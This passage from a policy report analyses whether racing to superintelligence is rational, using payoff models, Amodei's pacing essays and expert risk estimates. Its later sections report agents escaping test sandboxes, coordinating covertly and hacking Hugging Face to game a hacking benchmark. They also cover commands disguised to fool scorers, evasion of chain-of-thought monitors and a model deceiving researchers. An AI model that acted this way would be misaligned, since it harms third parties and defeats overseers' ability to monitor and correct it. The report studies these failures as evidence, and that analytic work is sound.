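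In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until then, both earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. If AGI is far off and the careful path earns more in the meantime, caution can last. As AGI approaches, those returns matter less, and the choice depends more on how the countries weigh the prize against the danger. Aschenbrenner predicted that a treaty would break down just when governments began to take AGI seriously. In this model, his prediction holds for governments that care more about the prize than the danger, but those that fear the danger more would find restraint easier to sustain as AGI got closer.

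### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions needed to justify racing to superintelligence also make the race disastrous. The two assumptions, which they grant, are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

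Katzke and Futerman's most original point is that the rapid improvement needed to make superintelligence decisive would also make it hardest to control. If progress were gradual, other countries would copy the leader's system, build their own, or see defeat coming and step in. But if progress were very fast, control methods that worked on one system would have to work almost at once on a far more powerful one. A reader of the illustrative model therefore cannot freely pair a high D with a low p, and anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be decisive has to accept a higher chance of losing control. They take no position on how much higher, which remains an open question.

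The other two dangers are war and the concentration of power inside the winning country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. They argue that a nuclear-armed government would treat a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the fighting would stay limited. The racing country could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the implications of superintelligence, did not know how advanced the project was, or thought it could win the race itself. In the last case, the race would be close, without the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work.

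They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two figures.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

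That figure depends on how much worse they think racing is than restraint. With the payoffs in the illustrative stag hunt, a government needs to be about 57% confident that its rival is holding back. The result also depends on governments wanting security, not supremacy. A government that wanted to dominate would value Amodei's "eternal 1991" highly and might race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

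Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports their opponents' case for racing. In it, Washington is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned with its own survival will prefer a 10% risk to a 20% one, even though its choice also risks everyone else's lives. Katzke and Futerman propose lowering the 20% through an agreement that both sides can verify.

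### When would a pause pay?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out how bad a loss of control must be before a pause serves a country's own interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. In their analysis, a country can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take full precautions. They took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain.

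A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. For two equally capable countries with a fairly predictable race, the paper's formulas give these results:

- Both race if C is below about 1.6.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does, so they face a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the race is less predictable, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. They also fall when the loser keeps some of the benefits.

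A large lead produces a different result, called Subversion. A country with a 95% chance of winning has so little to gain by hurrying that it pauses. Its rival sees an opportunity and keeps racing unless C is nearly 4.

The paper calls its cautious option a moratorium, but in its formulas somebody still builds superintelligence, only more slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium would leave both countries without superintelligence, and might not offer either of them a safe victory later. So the thresholds apply better to two careful programmes than to the ban that Tegmark's institute wants.

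Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly believe losing control would do great harm. Leaders' decisions do depend more on how much harm they expect than on how much would actually occur. But their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on returning to office.

### Sabotage and war

Most of these models give a government two options, but it could also sabotage its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around this third option, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which might deter it from trying.

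Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a gloomier result. In his simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each ends up sabotaging the other. Adding superweapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

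The risk of war also weakens the case for racing alone. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, a country that raced alone could expect to gain 4.5. A 5% chance that its rival would respond with a war as harmful as losing control would eliminate that gain and turn the game back into a stag hunt.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how such a war might start without anyone planning it. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so two rivals might each expect to win. Leaders who fear losing their nuclear deterrent, even without good reason, could also be quick to fire in a crisis. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, arguing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between states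 more stable.

### Fear of dictatorship and fear of extinction

People who fear a permanent dictatorship more than extinction often favour racing. Whether that fear justifies racing depends on the chance of losing control because, as one of Tegmark's readers pointed out, people can rule through AI only if they keep control of it. Suppose that the rival is certain to race and would impose a permanent dictatorship if it won and kept control. In the illustrative model with a 30% chance of losing control, racing cuts the chance of dictatorship from 70% to 21%. If the chance of losing control is 90%, racing cuts the chance of dictatorship from 10% to 3%. The proportional reduction is the same, but it amounts to 49 percentage points in the first case and only 7 in the second. If the rival is only 50% likely to race and the chance of losing control is still 90%, racing looks like a terrible choice,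 because it lowers the chance of dictatorship from 5% to 3% but raises the overall chance of losing control from 45% to 90%.

People also disagree about values. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship worse than extinction may have a reason to race even when losing control is certain. Suppose D is 150, a race between the two sides always ends in disaster, and a rival working alone would succeed half the time. Racing is then the better choice if the rival is more than 80% likely to go ahead, because it prevents the rival from succeeding.

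Few advocates of the entente strategy would say that defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project, when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. A government that cares only about its own survival might count the two outcomes as equal, since it would be finished either way. Its citizens could survive a conquest but not extinction, so they have reason to disagree.

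When Noosphere89 raised the fear of dictatorship, Tegmark replied that even someone who thought dictatorship far more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said the same was true of China. In his view, the US and China could both keep improving controllable AI while nuclear weapons still deterred either from trying to conquer the other. That outcome is the 0 in the model, and it requires China to hold back as well. Noosphere89 agreed that the fear of dictatorship did not justify AI companies racing to AGI, but thought the evidence that China's leaders worried more than Western ones was fairly weak.

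### The numbers that decide it

Most of the dispute is about p, r and D. W would matter as much to a government that wanted supremacy for its own sake, but the case for the entente strategy presents racing mainly as protection against a Chinese victory, so it depends on D. It also requires r to be high and p to be moderate. Tegmark thinks p is very high. Rendall and colleagues dispute the claim that r is high, since they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

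Uncertainty about r matters much less when p is high. With p and s at 0.9, a coalition loses 4.2 points if it holds back when its rival was always going to race, and 90.8 if it races when its rival would have held back. Anyone who accepts Tegmark's view of control can therefore favor holding back without knowing much about what China would do. With p and s at 0.3, the coalition loses 29.4 and 35.6 points by the same two mistakes, and the right choice depends mostly on what China would do.

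## Would a long lead make the race safe?

Defenders of the entente strategy reply that a race is dangerous when it is close. A company with a rival just behind it will be tempted to skip tests, while a company far ahead has time to run them. If that is right, a large American lead protects people from losing control of AI as well as from the Chinese Communist Party, and giving up the lead would make disaster more likely.

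### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on how many months the United States leads by. He expects that with a lead of only two months, the country would fear a Chinese intelligence explosion and rush through its own. Its AI systems would go from roughly human ability to being vastly smarter than humans within months, and nobody would dare to slow down long enough to make the important decisions well. He thinks even a narrow win might leave the world close to destroying itself.

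With a two-year lead, the coalition could "cash in" part of it, giving up some of its advantage to get safety right. He suggests that it could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check its systems, or move a large share of its compute from making models more capable to alignment research.

Amodei made the same argument to ChinaTalk in early 2025. Opponents of AI regulation argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he called that "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to open a gap. If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile.

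Both men treat a lead as time the leader can use for caution. If the rival keeps up its pace, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, whether the leader stops completely for that month or runs at half speed for two. A six-month delay would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months. But CAISI, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind the American frontier in 2026. The same delay would cut that lead to about two months, which Aschenbrenner considers too short for any caution. It would eliminate the lead over GLM-5.2, which CAISI put six months behind. Anthropic thinks the democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave more time for caution, but they do not have that lead yet.

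Aschenbrenner's beliefs about speed also make a lead harder to use. He thinks a few months might separate human-level systems from superhuman ones during an intelligence explosion, so the six-month delay he recommends in the middle of one would sacrifice a lot of progress. The plan is still consistent, since 18 months of the lead would remain, but the leader would have to be confident of how far ahead it is when its rival has strong reasons to hide its best work.

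A lead also makes only the leader's own system safer. A rival 18 months behind that kept racing would reach the same point 18 months later, perhaps with no more care, and an AI that escaped in China would threaten Americans too. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he wants the coalition to offer once victory is clear, in which the rival accepts safety rules. Amodei's answer, written in November 2026, is that well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. If the rival refuses the deal and the defence fails, the lead will only have delayed the danger.

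### What Amodei has written about slowing down

Amodei has written about racing and slowing down in several essays since *Machines of Loving Grace*. His position has changed a lot on one point and very little on another.

Dario Amodei's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025) is mostly about power. He expected that by 2026 or 2027, making an AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, there would be two AI powers, and Beijing might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies might lead alone, at least for a while. He therefore thought well-enforced chip controls mattered most, though he said he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. Anthropic took the same line a few weeks later in its statement on the Paris AI Action Summit.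 It proposed three subjects for the next summit to focus on, and listed the need for democracies to keep the lead before the risks of AI.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discussed loss of control at length, which he had not done in 2024. He rejected the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thought rested on an overly tidy theory about incentives. He accepted the weaker claim that misalignment is a real risk because training is unpredictable and some of the strange behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive. He also reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its successor without help.

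His remedies were still modest. He wanted limited rules at first, mainly so that people could learn whether the evidence justified stronger ones. He thought stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because autocracies would carry on if the democracies held back, but he saw room for a slight slowdown. He repeated his ChinaTalk proposal without the figures, arguing that if the coalition denied autocracies chips for a few years, it could use that buffer to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

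By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had decided that the time for limited rules was over. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve before they carry passengers. He proposed that independent testers examine each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He listed export controls among the earlier measures that had kept options open but were no longer enough.

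These deployment rules would slow a company's sales more than its research. A developer that could not release a model might still use it internally to build the next one, and in a race to superintelligence that internal use matters more. Amodei partly addressed this by including automated research among the four dangers, but his proposal gave the government power over deployment and did not limit how fast companies could train.

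### The September 2026 essay

The larger change came that autumn, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he took as a warning of what a more capable swarm might do.

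He had not said this earlier because, when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought they could not say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and why. In his view, spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

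"Pacing" does not mean stopping. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes to get there in three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and they examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
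2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants the second step to preserve the coalition's advantage. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he writes that the largest possible lead over autocracies would give democracies the "breathing room" to pace effectively. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore combines the slowdown with limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that go to China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against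 unauthorised distillation. He would seek agreement with Beijing at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, which he thinks unlikely.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if China slowed down more. If American companies agreed to advance at 70% of their present pace, China would have to fall below 70% of its own for the lead to grow. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a seven-month lead, the average Epoch AI has measured since 2023, would be gone in about 23 months. Export controls have been in force for most of the time since 2023 without making the gap much wider, so Amodei is relying on tighter controls to widen it.

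Chinese companies that learn partly by copying American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly, so their own progress might slow too, which could help him. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect would be.

Without it, his figures are inconsistent. He hopes for a delay of a year or two, but CAISI's measurements put the coalition's lead at six to eight months. In 2025 he wanted to gain a two-year lead first and then use a quarter of it, but in 2026 he wants the democracies to start slowing before they have such a lead. As Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, he does concede that the size of the lead limits how far they can slow.

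In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the steps into an outline for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without people in the loop. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

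He has dropped the half of the entente strategy that called for scaling quickly, as he urged in 2024, and now wants companies in democracies to slow down together. He still opposes stopping alone, supports chip controls to hold the rival back, and believes that autocracies must not reach powerful AI first.

Altman replied on the day the September essay appeared. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He did not mention China in his post or say how much OpenAI would slow down. In 2024 he had presented the choice as one between American and authoritarian leadership. By 2026, Kumari reports, he named the two main risks as loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company.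 Elon Musk also said that Amodei was right.

The two commitments that followed are welcome, but they slow development only slightly. An evaluator inside OpenAI can report that a training run is going too fast, but someone still has to act on that report to slow it.

### Would a leader spend its lead?

A lead gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader may decide to keep the lead instead. The illustrative model from the previous section scores victory as 10, a rival's victory as −50 and a loss of control as −100. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing control. A long safety check would let the rival come closer and cut the chance of winning to 70%. In the model, the check is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of losing control to below about 21%.

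If the leader considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control, a loss of 100, the check has to bring the risk down to 10%. The people most afraid of China would therefore require the largest reduction in risk from a safety measure before giving up part of the lead for it. They are also the most likely to have raced hard for the lead in the first place.

President Trump's reaction fits this pattern. He opposed the calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and must not lose that advantage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would treat a lead as a reason to slow down at the critical moment. That moment may not have come yet, so Trump's position in 2026 doesn't settle what a president would do during an intelligence explosion, when the danger would be easier to see but the pressure to continue would also be stronger.

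Formal models give the defenders some support. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, a country almost certain to win pauses while its weaker rival keeps racing. The New Indian Express interprets Amodei's essay as a plan for this situation and criticizes him for relying on cutting the rival's supply of chips, because in the model the rival stops only as its own fear of catastrophe rises. The criticism is fair but incomplete, since cutting the supply would still matter if it kept the rival's chance of winning low while the leader paused.

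The clearest evidence of how a company behaves when its lead is small comes from Anthropic. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. It said it might loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and replaced that promise with a weaker position that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

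There is a serious case for the new rule. If one careful company stops while equally capable rivals continue, it falls behind the frontier and loses the influence it might have had over how others build AI. Amodei emphasizes this influence, saying that when recruits tell other employers they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those employers quickly become interested in it too.

The change still supports the defenders' premise better than their conclusion. It confirms that a company with a rival close behind will not promise to stop, as Aschenbrenner predicted of countries. It does not show that a company far ahead would stop, since no company has yet been far ahead and found its safeguards inadequate. And if every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader could be obliged to pause, and no company would be if the leaders were level.

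The lead of six to eight months that CAISI measured belongs to American companies as a group, not to any one of them. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead that others will struggle to catch them. If either slowed down alone, the other would take its customers long before any Chinese company did. The coalition can use its lead to slow down only if its companies agree to do so together or a government makes them, so the second of Amodei's three steps matters most to the argument about leads.

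Karpf (2026) doubts that the companies will slow down on their own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* calls a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning this race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position has a lot to lose by slowing first. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

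### The cost of getting ahead

A coalition can widen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival, but only slowing its rival leaves more time for safety. Suppose AGI would arrive in five years if the democracies did not hurry, and a determined push brings it forward to three years and gives them a one-year lead. If they spend the whole lead on caution, AGI arrives in four years, so the world has a year less to prepare than if they had never pushed.

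The example's result depends on its numbers, but with any numbers, running faster gains time only if it lengthens the lead by more months than it brings AGI forward. Chip controls, guarded laboratories and measures against distillation lengthen the lead without bringing the coalition's own AGI closer, which makes Amodei's 2026 position easier to defend than his 2024 position.

Racing can also make others race. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension". He says his company does more to raise the industry's safety standards when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls the hoped-for rise in standards a "race to the top", and says this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

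Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes this as an admission. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so draws others into both races. That would be worthwhile if the standards at the top were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can still pull others upward, though less powerfully, when it is not in the lead. If so, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence from second place while doing less to speed everyone up.

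Amodei could reply that if nobody could learn much about alignment from the models of 2023, losing a year then did less harm than losing one now, and faster progress gave researchers models they can learn from sooner. Some safety work does need capable models. But governments also need time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with Beijing, and none of that had to wait for better AI. Amodei himself complained in June 2026 that legislation moves far too slowly for the technology, and he worried that even the latest government measures were at least a year behind.

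### How much safety would the months buy?

The arguments so far depend on extra months lowering the risk. Amodei argues that they would, because the remaining problems largely depend on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see what happens inside them, and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks these choices can make the risk "very small", so a year or two of slower progress would be worth a lot. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If alignment needs a scientific advance that nobody can schedule, a longer lead would give researchers more chances to find it but wouldn't guarantee that they do.

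Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that if the leading company were about three months ahead and willing to spend that time on preventing misalignment, the risk of an AI takeover would still be around 20%. He expects the risk to be lower with a longer lead, as the strategy's defenders claim, and higher if the leader ignores the problem. His figure is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

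A 20% risk is far below Tegmark's figure of over 90%, but it would still be an extraordinary gamble for a government to take on its citizens' behalf. In the illustrative model, a coalition that raced at this risk and was certain to beat its rival would score −12. It would score −60 if it held back while the rival raced at the same risk, and 0 if both held back. On these numbers, the coalition should race only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival would race even if the coalition held back.

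That calculation is too favorable to the leader, because a company that has just used up its three-month lead can no longer be certain of winning. At the 70% chance of victory used earlier, racing scores about −26, and the coalition should hold back unless it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to race. Even a leader sure of victory would have to get the risk below about 9%, less than half of Greenblatt's estimate, for racing to be better than neither side racing. A two-year lead might achieve that, but no one has shown how quickly the risk falls as the lead grows.

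## How likely is the winner to lose control?

Tegmark's conclusion depends on the claim that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. In 2024 he supported that claim mainly by pointing out that nobody had a plan. Since then, AI systems have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and developers have published measurements of how well they can monitor their newest models.

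### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent (an AI system that works through a task on its own) software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. It ran each agent in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents.

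The isolation failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

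The agents' attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. They had worked out a general way to cheat within hours, but they inferred from a paper about the test that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked.

Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was a solution. At least one refused to take part and called the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Training had not made the models reliably respect the limits they could identify.

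OpenAI thinks training may have made matters worse. In one of the runs that produced the main model behind the attack, training rewarded attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system, and these attempts became more common. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during a run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment failed as much as security did. This fits Tegmark's warning that trainers can reward only the behaviour they see.

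OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent left the first message during training on 12 May. One team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not know how much it mattered. They repaired the system the agents had been using and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and almost ten weeks after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

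Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. METR says nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where the report marks a gap. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their work supports the reported numbers of agents and messages and the description of the agents' reasoning. They did not check OpenAI's explanation of the causes or whether its repairs worked.

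METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether a company's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One LessWrong reader wanted them to have the same access as American air-crash investigators, required by law if companies refuse to give it.

### Other incidents, and what the companies did

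Other companies' models have also broken into real systems. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several cases from 2026. Claude models reached three organisations between April and July after an outside contractor's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. A Gemini model breached three companies in May after a similar mistake. In June, an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government website for health statistics. The list is second-hand, and most public information about these cases comes from the companies.

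The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, counted over 300 incidents reported in July, nearly twice June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The observatory's reports range from systems ignoring instructions to systems escaping their users' control. The increase is hard to interpret because more people are using agents and news of the Hugging Face attack probably prompted more reports.

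OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in response to these problems. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a slowdown because of the July attack and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

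OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with live internet access cut off, after having teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents escaped their environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses they found. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This doesn't rule out that a more determined agent could find one.

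METR and Redwood reported in October that, in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

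OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

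The cancellation supports both sides. It weakens the idea that competition always overrides caution, because OpenAI found a fault before release and gave up the product despite fierce commercial competition. But the update was too unreliable to sell even though OpenAI had been tightening its alignment requirements since July and, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model to date.

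### The developers' own measurements

Developers publish a safety report, or system card, with each major model. OpenAI's cards rate how dangerous a model's abilities could be before any safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is rated Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons. It is also the first model OpenAI has released rated High for self-improvement, meaning it could help substantially with AI research. These ratings describe what the model could do and give little evidence of whether it would do it against its users' wishes.

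The alignment tests in the same card bear more directly on Tegmark's claim. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

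Its abilities therefore grew while its alignment stayed about level and part of the monitoring got worse. This is the clearest evidence for Tegmark's claim, and it comes from a company with an incentive to report the opposite. But it covers only one step between two models, and Mowshowitz notes that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

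A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which could make good alignment scores misleading. Mowshowitz suspects that recognising tests also lowered the model's scores on dangerous skills. OpenAI found that the model had improved little in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a critic on LessWrong similarly argues that some of the earlier model's apparently better-aligned behaviour could be a warning sign.

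Anthropic was more reassuring in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which put the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions at "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed. The later break-ins by other Claude models are compatible with that judgement because they fell far short of catastrophe. But the judgement covered one model with limited abilities, so a government cannot infer from it what to expect from a superintelligence.

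Optimists also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research itself, so that control improves as fast as capability. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on this, and a model good enough to improve its successor might also be good enough to study its successor's goals. But the results would be hard to trust. OpenAI's card warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that such work might look ordinary. In July, METR found a small version of this problem. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had disguised the command it was running as a different one. These attempts were small, easy to notice and meant to fool the scoring program, but people would have read the same records.

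### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Estimates vary enormously, partly because people are estimating different things. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, debated long-term risks. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The table gives the median answers from both, along with estimates from individuals.

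| Who, and when | What they were estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked with different wording | The same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
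| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Max Tegmark and three students, 2025 | A future superintelligence escapes human control | Above 90% |

The two answers from the 2023 survey can't both be right, because that outcome can't be more likely to come from loss of control than from all AI-related causes together. Grace and her colleagues put the questions to different groups of researchers, and those whose question named a cause gave a higher figure. If a change of wording can double the median, small differences between these estimates mean little.

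Tegmark's figure is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, while the survey figures include the chance that nobody does. A researcher who thought superintelligence had a 25% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of escaping control if it did, would report an overall risk of 5%. The payoff model earlier in this report requires the conditional risk, which is 20% in this example. This difference explains some of the gap between the surveys and Tegmark, but not a gap as large as the one between 0.38% and 90%.

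The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, gives no single figure for the likelihood of losing control. It judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. The report described a loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain it, whereas OpenAI did regain control in July.

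Other experts define loss of control more broadly. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He was referring to agents that took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The agents kept control of it for several days, mostly because nobody had noticed them, and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening.

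### Why these incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence

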